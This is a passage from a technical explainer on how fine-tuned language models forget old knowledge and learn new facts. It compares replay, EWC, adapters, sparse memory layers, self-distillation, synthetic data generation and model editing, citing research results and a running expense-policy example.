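The two-weight model shows, however, that the relationship can't be a strict law. The weights (3,1) and (3,−1) give the same output on the new input, so any measurement of that output is the same for both, yet only (3,1) spoils the old answer. KL on the new task must therefore predict forgetting because of which weights ordinary training tends to reach, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. They found the same trade-off for supervised fine-tuning in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, but leave open whether the link with KL holds in the largest models.

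On-policy training can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives. If the model has never seen the 75-pound limit and says "50 pounds" almost every time, there will be no correct answers to reward. One way to address this is self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with access to the new information supplies the training targets.

### Sharp conflicts and slow drift

Ren and colleagues offer part of the missing mechanism. They distinguish collision, in which a few training tokens flatly contradict what the model expects, from erosion, in which many small pushes add up. They detect collisions with a quantity they call token energy:

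$$E = 1 - 2\pi(y) + \sum_j \pi(j)^2$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the training token and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model gives 98% to "50" and 1% to "75", and the training text says "75", the energy is about 1.94, close to the maximum of 2. Such tokens are common in off-policy text and rare in the model's own answers. When Ren and colleagues skipped tokens with an energy above 1.8 or 1.5, the model kept more of its general ability, and its score on the new mathematics task changed by at most 2.6 points. But the filter would also skip the token that corrects the expense limit, because correcting an outdated fact the model is sure of produces the same high energy as a harmful conflict.

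Ren and colleagues trained models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, which often begin with phrases like "To solve this", and measured how much probability the models gave to the letters A to D when asked multiple-choice questions. That probability fell even though no single training token conflicted strongly with it, and skipping tokens did little to prevent the decline. Training in a different answer format from the one used in deployment protected the deployed behaviour much better.

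Some of what benchmarks record as forgetting may thus be a change of habit, but probably not all of it. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how closely trained models' internal arrangement of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs matched the base model's, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and those trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56.

### Losing the ability to learn

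Forgetting is a decline in performance on old tasks, while loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new ones. A model can have either without the other. In the table of scores, forgetting lowers the scores for claims after the model moves on to contracts. Loss of plasticity would show up as a lower score on emails, measured straight after training on them, than a fresh copy of the base model could reach after the same training.

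In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in sequence, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of object. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. In related experiments, many of the networks' internal units had become almost inactive. Resetting a few little-used units at a time preserved the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues add that the problem may not occur when the number of tasks is small, as it is for most owners.

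There is now evidence from language models too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens of one language before moving to the next. After every full cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly, though the slowdown began later in the larger ones. The fitted trend suggests the slowdown would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

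By that estimate, a firm's own data would hardly matter. Biderman and colleagues' programming questions came to 73 million tokens, about 1/25,000 of 1.8 trillion. But the developer's original training counts too, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw the same decline when they mixed all the languages together from the start. Today's leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so a small open-weight model might be past the point where the decline begins before anyone downloads it. That is a long extrapolation from small models, and the measured effect was small.

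Ren and colleagues tested a situation closer to an owner's by continuing to train existing language models on about 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research. Later versions of the models learned mathematics, programming and general question-answering more slowly, but showed no comparable slowdown on more PubMed text. Restoring the original values of the final layer, which turns the model's internal signals into token scores, recovered part of the lost learning speed. Adapted language models can therefore lose plasticity, at least after long training on one kind of text. The evidence is weaker for a series of short fine-tuning jobs, and a firm that starts each monthly version from the base model doesn't accumulate the damage.

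## Which training methods reduce forgetting?

The two-weight model would have kept its old answer if it had trained on the old and new examples together. Replay does the same for a large model by mixing old data into the new training data.

Replay is easy for anything the owner taught the model. A firm that trained on claims last year can mix some of them into this year's training data on contracts, and a firm that restarts from the base model every month with its whole dataset already replays everything it has taught. The base model's original abilities are harder to protect without the developer's data. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a substitute for that data. The company wanted to train Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, so it took the questions from Tulu 3, a public chat dataset, had Qwen3-8B answer them, and mixed the answers in with the documents. Answers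 from Qwen3-8B preserved its chat abilities better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, as *RL's Razor* would suggest.

Replay also requires more training as a model learns more, because there is more old material to repeat. This matters to a large lab, but hardly to a firm with a few thousand documents. Privacy may be the bigger obstacle. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that replay requires keeping sensitive training data. A firm may have promised its customers that it would delete last year's claims.

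### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old examples during the new training. It estimates beforehand how much each weight matters to the old tasks, then makes the important ones expensive to change. The loss becomes

$$L'(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

where $w_i^*$ is the weight's value after the old training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$, called the Fisher information, comes from running the model on old data. It is the average squared slope of the log probability of the answers with respect to that weight, so it is large if a small change in the weight would alter those probabilities a lot.

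In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to the old input (1,1), so $F$ is 1 for each. With $\lambda = 1$ and half the squared error as the loss, training on the new example ends at the weights (2,1). The new input then gives 2 instead of 3, and the old one gives 3 instead of 2. The weights (3,−1) would get both right, but EWC penalises them heavily because it adds up a separate penalty for each weight's change, without accounting for how the two changes cancel out. With a penalty that also covered pairs of weights, training would reach (3,−1), but for a model with 8 billion weights, that penalty would need a table of 64 quintillion numbers.

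Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* that even the simple version of weight regularization takes about three times the model's memory, because the software has to store a frozen copy of the old weights and an importance value for each one. They reduced the memory needed by applying the regularization penalty to a single LoRA adapter shared by all tasks. In a sequence of image-recognition tasks, this raised final accuracy from 83.0% to 87.9%.

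There is some evidence from language too. *GAIN* (2026) combined EWC with LoRA on GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model, and trained it on one kind of text after another. Without a penalty, the model's score improved by 24.3% on new domains and worsened by 11.7% on earlier ones. A light penalty reduced the decline on earlier domains to 3.3% and barely affected learning on new ones. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, the model's score on earlier domains ended up better than before, but the improvement on new ones shrank to 14.7%. The method requires knowing where one domain ends and the next begins, because it measures importance at that point. An owner who wants to protect the base model's original abilities would also have to measure importance on substitute text, which is the same problem that replay has.

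### One adapter per task

A firm can avoid interference between tasks by training a separate adapter for each one, such as claims, contracts and emails, on the same frozen base model. Training the emails adapter can't damage the claims adapter because they share no trainable weights. Storage grows with every task, which Zheng and colleagues raise as an objection, but each rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama adds only about 90 megabytes.

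Choosing the right adapter can be difficult. If claims arrive through the claims system, a one-line rule is enough, but an email that disputes a claim and quotes the contract could go to any of the three adapters. A small classifier can choose, but when it chooses wrongly, the model answers without the training it needed. Separate adapters also give up forward transfer, such as the four points that training on claims added to the invented score for contracts. And they don't help when something changes within a task. The new expense limit would overwrite the old one in the expenses adapter, just as it would in the full model.

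Researchers have built the same idea into the models themselves. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) describes a design in which each new domain gets its own expert, a separate block of weights, and all other weights stay frozen. The freezing is essential because every token passes through the attention weights, so training them on a new domain would change them for all domains.

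### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning isolates knowledge at a much finer scale. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer in place of one of its feedforward layers. A feedforward layer processes each token separately and uses all its weights every time. The memory layer is a trained table of a million slots, each with a key, which determines when the model uses the slot, and a value, which is what the slot contributes.

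For each token, the layer computes a query, a list of numbers to compare with the keys. It selects the 32 slots whose keys match best, gives them weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of their values. It does this four times in parallel with different queries. The layer does not use the rest of the table for that token.

Training only the slots that a new fact uses might seem enough to protect everything else. It isn't, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and nearly every text uses them. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that finds words common in one document but rare elsewhere. For slot $i$, the score is

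$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln \frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current training batch used slot $i$, $N$ is the number of batches of ordinary background text, and $n(i)$ is the number of those batches that used the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches. If a grammar slot accounts for 4% of the current batch's lookups and appears in 999 background batches, its score is 0.04 × ln(1,001/1,000), or 0.00004. A slot that accounts for 0.4% of the lookups and appears in nine background batches scores 0.018, about 460 times as much. At each step, the software trains the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

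To test sparse memory fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using a batch of paraphrases for each. They measured forgetting by the drop in the model's F1, a word-overlap score, on a set of real search questions called NaturalQuestions. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% after LoRA and by 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, with which the model learned the new facts at least as well. The model also forgot less with sparse memory fine-tuning when it learned from a stream of Wikipedia passages.

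Part of the gap comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The sparse method used plain gradient steps (SGD), while the other two used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. When all three used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less than the others, but its advantage was smaller. SGD also reduced forgetting in the LoRA runs, but those runs learned less. The best of them had an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions. Runs with learning rates too small to have any effect scored 0.14 on NaturalQuestions.

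Owners face a more basic obstacle, which is that the usual open-weight models have no memory layers. Goyal and colleagues tried to add them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model small enough for a laptop. They removed three feedforward layers, put untrained memory layers in their place, and trained these on general conversations until the model worked again. The result could learn trivia with less damage than full fine-tuning caused. But removing working layers does harm of its own, as the same four researchers found in a follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). This time they also tried keeping the old layers and adding memory alongside them, then trained each version on multiple-choice medical exam questions:

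| Model | Medical questions | General trivia | Error on ordinary text (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory replaces old layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Memory added alongside | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The added memory layers preserved the old abilities almost completely, but the model gained only 2.5 points on the medical questions, about half as much as with LoRA. A fairer test would have stopped the LoRA run at a 2.5-point gain and measured the forgetting there. The scores are also low for questions with four options, where random guessing scores 25%. The layers made the model about 10% bigger, and unlike a LoRA adapter, they can't be merged into the existing weights. For now, sparse memory is mainly of interest to developers, who could build the layers in before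 releasing a model.

### Self-distillation from examples

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) trains a model on its own answers even when none of them is right, by showing the right answer to a second copy of the model. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*; Shenfeld was also the first author of *RL's Razor*. The copy that sees the answer is the teacher, and the copy in training is the student. For the expense limit, one round would go like this:

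1. The software picks a question $x$, such as "What can I claim for a client dinner?", and a demonstration $c$, which is an example answer that gives the 75-pound limit.
2. The student, which has only the question, writes its own answer: "You can claim up to 50 pounds."
3. The teacher reads the question, the demonstration and the student's answer. At each position in that answer, it calculates probabilities for the next token. After "up to" it favours "75".
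4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way towards the student's, and the next round begins.

The student keeps its usual phrasing, because the teacher is nearly the same model and agrees with most of what the student wrote. Only the number comes under strong pressure. Supervised fine-tuning would also push the student towards the wording of the demonstration. The objective is to minimise

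$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)} \right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi$ is the teacher, and the average runs over answers $y$ that the student writes.

Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by swapping the two models inside the KL divergence at each token. A calculation suggests why. Suppose the student gives "50" a probability of 99% and "75" 1%, and the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. With the formula as written, the gradient on the student's score for "75" has a size of 0.07, because the student's own probability for that token scales it down. With the models swapped, it is 0.94. The swap therefore pushes the student much harder towards tokens it hardly ever produces, which is what learning new facts requires.

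The slow-moving teacher also came from trial and error. A teacher that never changed fell behind the student, while one that copied the student after every step made training unstable because small errors passed back and forth between the two and grew.

To test the method on new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. These articles were not in the training data of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. During SDFT, the teacher had the article and the answer in its context window. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

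| Method | All details correct | Correct, with nothing false | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the questions | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Retrieval, always given the right article | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Continued pre-training (first row), in which the model learns to predict the text of the documents, produced a model that could seldom answer questions about them. An owner who trains directly on company documents may get the same result. The other methods owed much of their higher scores to the questions used in training. When the SDFT teacher had only the article without the worked answer, the student's strict score fell from 89% to 75%. An owner who wants the higher score therefore has to pay for question-writing as well as training.

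Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on three skills in sequence: calling software tools, answering science questions and answering medical questions. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. With SDFT, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, though the researchers acknowledge some loss of general ability. A further test suggests that SDFT's advantage comes from using the student's own answers. When the student trained on the same teacher's answers, instead of having the teacher assess its own, it did worse on the tool task.

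*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation based on a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning. In this model, supervised fine-tuning drives the probability of an old correct path towards zero if the path conflicts with the new task, but doesn't affect other paths. Self-distillation changes less and keeps the old paths usable.

SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, mostly because the student has to write answers during training. It also needs a model that can learn from an example in its context window. On the science questions, SDFT scored lower than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. Some students also picked up odd habits, such as beginning answers with "Based on the text" when only the teacher had been given a text.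 Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

### When the teacher knows too much

Many recent open-weight models are thinking models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Self-distillation can make them worse at reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on mathematics problems, with a teacher that could read the full solution. All five then scored lower on competition problems. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while a 7-billion-weight OLMo model fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

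A teacher model that already has the solution doesn't need to reconsider its steps, so it gives a low probability to "But wait" when the student writes it. Training then makes the phrase rarer, even though it often comes just before the student catches a mistake. In a version of the experiment with a larger teacher, giving the teacher the solution reduced the frequency of "wait" in the student's writing from 3.85 to 2.54 per thousand tokens, and the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. Training with the same teacher without the solution raised accuracy to 39.2%, so the extra information caused the damage, not distillation itself.

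The losses appeared when the models were allowed roughly 32,000 tokens or more per answer. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they reached an answer in fewer tokens. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm. Switching off reasoning during training avoided the loss almost completely for one model. With reasoning switched on for the test, it scored 59.1% before training and 59.0% after.

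Kaur and colleagues did not test continual learning, so their results don't contradict the three-skill experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues raised the score of a thinking model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while supervised fine-tuning on short answers lowered it to 23.5%. The results may differ because this model had a lot to learn about medicine, whereas Kaur and colleagues' models were already good at competition mathematics and depended on checking their own work. A firm that uses a thinking model for long, difficult jobs should test it on those jobs before and after further training.

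Other researchers have since tried SDFT on more models, with mixed results. In *iSDFT*, Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained four models on tool use and on science questions. SDFT beat supervised fine-tuning in five of the eight cases. It lost clearly with Qwen3-1.7B on tool use, scoring 52.5% against 62.8%. With OLMo3-7B-Think on science, it reached only 13.6%, while a version of supervised fine-tuning that weights tokens unequally reached 61.9%. All methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that SDPO, a related method that learns from feedback instead of demonstrations, caused more forgetting than ordinary reinforcement learning over four successive tasks.

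Khamis and colleagues propose two changes to SDFT. The first is to aim for a target between the student's probabilities $P$ and the teacher's $T$:

$$Q(v) \propto P(v)^{1-\lambda} \, T(v)^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, if the student gives "75" a probability of 1% and the teacher gives it 95%, the target is about 30%. The software calculates $\lambda$ for each token from an overall limit on the teacher's influence, and raises that limit during training. The second change is a small penalty for moving away from the original base model. Without it, many small steps can add up to a large change, because each step is limited only relative to the one before.

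The new version beat SDFT in seven of the eight cases and matched it in the other. The penalty did most to protect old abilities. With it, 73% of the scores on general benchmarks rose or stayed within half a point of the base model's, compared with 52% for the best alternative. But it made almost no difference to forgetting in the one test that trained two skills in sequence. After 300 steps on science questions, the model had lost 2.0 points on tool use with the new version and 2.1 with SDFT.

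Self-distillation can also make a new habit appear in answers where it doesn't belong. Applied Compute, a company that builds custom models for businesses, trained Qwen3-4B to write "pinapple" for "pineapple", as a stand-in for the unusual formats that firms use internally. Feng and Vaid (2026), in *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation*, report that self-distillation kept the model's score on school mathematics at about 93%, while supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers lowered it to 89.5%. But after a second round with an updated teacher, the self-distilled model mentioned the fruit in 35% of its answers to questions unrelated to food. Feng and Vaid reduced this to 6.5% by training only on the few tokens per answer that another language model picked out as relevant to the new spelling.

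Feng and Vaid's appendix describes a simpler alternative. They had Qwen3-4B answer the questions itself, used search-and-replace to change the word, and fine-tuned the model on the edited answers with ordinary supervised training. The model then used only the new spelling in 84% of its answers, compared with 74% for their own method. It never mentioned the fruit in unrelated answers, and its mathematics score stayed at 93.0%. Feng and Vaid call this approach impractical in general, because a firm's examples usually come from existing records, but it is practical for small corrections. A firm could let its assistant answer 200 questions about expenses, change 50 to 75 wherever it means the meal limit, and train on those answers.

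### Restoring old behaviour afterwards

Thinking Machines instead let training on internal documents damage the model for their company assistant, and then repaired it. They measured knowledge with questions about the company, and behaviour with IF-eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, such as keeping to a required length or format.

| Qwen3-8B | Company questions | Instruction following |
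|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Qwen3-8B wrote its own chat data as a substitute for replay data. Training on these chat data prevented most of the damage but reduced how much the model learned. No mixture kept instruction following at its original level, not even one made up entirely of chat data. With LoRA, the model learned less about the company and still lost some of its old behaviour.

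A model can get worse by training on its own answers. Suppose it uses two wordings equally often, but seven of the ten answers sampled for a batch use the first. Supervised fine-tuning on that batch pushes the model towards the first wording. The next batch is unbalanced in some other way, and the model gradually drifts from where it started. Thinking Machines saw this happen when they trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers at any learning rate large enough to be useful.

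Distillation avoids the problem by using the original model as a fixed teacher. The damaged model answers general chat questions, and the original Qwen3-8B computes the probability of each token in those answers. Training then moves the damaged model's probabilities toward the original's. Once they match, further batches don't change the model, whatever wording they contain. The score on company questions rose from 36% to 41% even though this stage used no company documents, presumably because the damaged model had retained knowledge that was missing from its answers.

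This method suits owners of open-weight models unusually well, because they have the original weights and can use them to retrain the old behaviour as often as necessary. The evidence from the company assistant is limited to one model and one test of behaviour, and it comes from Thinking Machines, who sell the training service they used. Shenfeld and colleagues tried the same kind of repair after supervised fine-tuning on their three skills and got a weaker result, recovering only some of the lost general ability.

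Thinking Machines suggests keeping a model up to date by alternating between training on new documents and restoring the old behaviour, but it ran this cycle only once. A firm that repeated the cycle every month would also need to preserve what the model learned in earlier months. The original Qwen3-8B can't serve as the teacher for that material because it was never trained on it, so the firm would have to replay its older documents or use last month's model as a second teacher.

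## Can facts be written into the weights one after another?

A model trained on the sentence "The meal limit is 75 pounds" from a firm's expenses policy may recite the limit but still reject a 70-pound dinner, because the training never made "yes" a more likely answer to a question about that dinner. Models trained on "A is B" also struggle to learn that B is A, which researchers call the reversal curse. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, estimate that a model needs hundreds to thousands of different statements of a fact to learn it. Well-known subjects such as linear algebra already get that many across textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and code, but a firm's expenses policy may state the meal limit only once.

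### Generating the missing restatements

Yang and colleagues had a language model write the missing text. Their method, EntiGraph, first prompts the model to list the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then takes two or three entities at a time and prompts the model to explain how they relate in the document. Given an expenses policy, it might pick client dinners and the Leeds office, and produce a paragraph explaining that a 60-pound client dinner in Leeds is over the limit until January.

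Yang and colleagues started with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. Their method, EntiGraph, used GPT-4 Turbo to turn these into 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much text. They trained Llama 3 8B on the result, with some general text as replay, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles, which it had to answer from memory. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the articles themselves left the model below its starting score, and plain rephrasing helped much less than EntiGraph. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the articles, so the small model had learned more about them than GPT-4 already knew. A search system over the articles raised the original model's accuracy to 60.4%, so training achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval. The trained model with the search system reached 62.6%.

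Rewriting helps even though it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which training stores only the relations that the text spells out. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, the trained model has both connections but not the one between A and C. A generated paragraph about A and C adds the missing connection. The same reasoning implies that the benefit is limited, because connections that don't follow from the documents never appear in the generated text, and later paragraphs increasingly repeat what earlier ones covered. The method also requires a lot of text. At the same ratio, a firm with 3 million tokens of documents would have to generate and train on about a billion tokens.

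In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model propose study strategies suited to each document, such as writing a quiz or, for a historical period, a timeline. The model then applied each strategy separately to produce training text. They compared this with simpler methods by training Llama 3.1 8B and testing it on obscure Wikipedia facts and companies' financial filings. Each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words.

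| Training text | Wikipedia facts | Filings, looking up a figure | Filings, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| None, but with the right document in context | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

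On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did nearly as well as the same model given the document. On the filings it fell well short, especially on the full set of questions, many of which require reasoning as well as recall. The question-and-answer text covered slightly more of the answers than the Active Reading text did, but the Active Reading text was more varied, which Lin and colleagues think explains why it worked better. They also found that the 8-billion-weight model learned no better from text written by a 70-billion-weight model than from its own, so an owner may not need a larger model to write the training text.

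Recall of the original facts dropped substantially when Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles, even though all the documents went into one training run. They restored it by using a higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text. When asked who received a certain award in 2010, one of the weaker intermediate models named the winner from another year.

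### Twenty facts in a row

An owner whose facts arrive one at a time faces a harder problem, and the most direct test of it comes from O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence. For each one they trained a new rank-16 LoRA adapter, merged it into the model, and started the next fact from the result. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. They tested each fact with five types of question that had not appeared in training:

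| Type | What the question asks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How Zorvathine changes phase | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to make solid Zorvathine liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a Zorvathine container can hold liquid nitrogen | No, it would melt |
| Counterfactual | How cooling affects it, unlike an ordinary metal | It melts |

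Strict grading accepted only a correct answer to the question. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that gave the relevant fact without using it properly, such as answering the nitrogen question by stating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. The difference between the two scores shows how often the model could recite a fact but not apply it. Under lenient grading, the original model scored 4% without the facts and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt.

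O'Neill and colleagues compared two kinds of training data. The repeated statements gave the same sentence in two formats. The varied examples were 24 texts per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in everyday situations, and contrasts with what people normally believe. After the model was trained on a single fact, the lenient score exceeded the strict one by 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements, but by only 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as many steps didn't help the model apply the fact, but training on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts did, although none of them showed the fact in use.

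The difference grew as the facts accumulated. After training on the twentieth, the model correctly answered 1% of strictly graded questions about the first nineteen if it was trained only on repeated statements, and 46% if it was trained only on varied examples. These figures exclude the counterfactual questions. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, with a copy of the current model as the teacher and the new fact in the teacher's instructions. Off-policy distillation, which trains on answers the teacher wrote beforehand, retained 13%. On-policy distillation, which trains on the student's own answers, retained 27% or 31%, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. Training on the model's own answers again did less damage, but supervised fine-tuning on varied examples beat both. One reason may be that those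 examples came from Claude Sonnet 5, a far stronger model than the distillation teacher, which had 4 billion weights and was already degraded by all the earlier updates. SDFT's good result on new facts came from a larger model that wasn't trained on them one at a time.

### Why later training matters more

It would be natural to assume that a fact lasts longer if the model learned it well. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by teaching the model one fact and then ten others, varying the training data for the first fact and for the later ones independently. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after all ten others:

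| First fact taught with | Ten later facts taught with repeated statements | Ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first fact by 37.6 points on average, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. If this holds for real facts, a firm that wants to keep its expense limit in the model has to make sure that everything it teaches afterwards does little damage, because teaching the limit thoroughly won't protect it.

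Training on varied texts may preserve earlier facts only because it changes the weights less. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, 24 steps on one sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on different texts, presumably because steps on the same sentence keep moving the weights in the same direction. They did not match the sizes of the updates, so smaller updates might preserve earlier facts just as well, whatever text the firm trains on.

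Reducing the overlap between adapters had no clear effect on accuracy. O-LoRA penalises a new adapter for reading the same directions in the model's internal signals as earlier adapters. It reduced the measured overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Strict accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to be strong evidence over three runs. The overlap was already close to zero without the penalty, so the interference must come from somewhere else.

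The lost facts also left traces. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact, before and after training. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact correctly, but in the median case 69% of the original rise in the statement's log probability remained. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact learned later. The earlier fact may still be in the weights even when the model produces a newer one instead. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. Part of the remaining rise could also come from training on the later facts, which were odd statements in the same format.

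Reaching even 46% made the model much worse at other tasks. On 100 general questions covering mathematics, knowledge and answer formatting, the model trained on varied examples fell from 81.0% to 62.3% as it was trained on the twenty facts. At 20 tokens each, the same facts would take up 400 tokens in a memory file and would not damage the model's general abilities.

The researchers work for Baseten, which sells model training and serving, though their results do not favor frequent weight updates. They did not replay earlier facts while training on new ones, and nearly all the facts contradicted what the model had learned before. A firm could avoid sequential updates by retraining from the base model on all twenty facts together.

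### Editing a fact directly

Model editing methods calculate a change to a few weight matrices that should alter one fact and leave the rest alone, instead of training the model on text. ROME does this for a single fact and MEMIT for thousands at once.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the procedure. Certain matrices in a model's early feedforward layers work roughly like lookup tables, turning an input signal, the key, into an output signal, the value. To change the president of the United States, the software takes the key that the model computes at the word "States". It then searches for a value that makes the model produce the new name. Finally, it solves for a change $\Delta$ to the matrix $W$ that minimises

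$$\|(W+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold those of existing knowledge. (The full version also weights the two terms.) In the two-weight model, the new key is (1,0) with the value 3, and the old key is (1,1) with the value 2. Solving this gives the weights (3,−1), which fit both and which training on the new example alone never found.

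Sequential edits cause trouble because each new solution protects the existing knowledge in $K_0$ but not the facts edited since, and the changes pile up in the same few matrices. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) measured the result on a realistic scale with WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches, built from changes to the public database Wikidata between February and July 2024. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. The performance of WISE, an editor designed for long sequences, declined over the first 10,000 updates until the model did no better than before editing.

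Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning did better than the editors. It worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, then declined. Blending the adapter's weights from before and after each batch kept performance steady to the end. These batches contained between 27,000 and 122,000 facts, so they resemble a firm's periodic updates more than single corrections. Retrieval did better still, but took up to twice as long to run. It answered 79% of reworded questions correctly, but hardly helped with questions that required two facts, because the search found both only 10% of the time.

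Editing methods have improved a great deal since then. Liu and colleagues prove that with the older methods the size of the edited matrix can grow in proportion to the number of edits. Adding earlier edits to the protected knowledge slows the worst case to logarithmic growth. Their own method puts a fixed limit on the growth by calculating, after each edit, the weights that would have resulted from making all the edits so far at once. It needs the original weights and a running total computed from the keys, but not a list of every past edit. In effect, the method restarts from the base model every time, as periodic retraining does, but with a tiny fraction of the computation.

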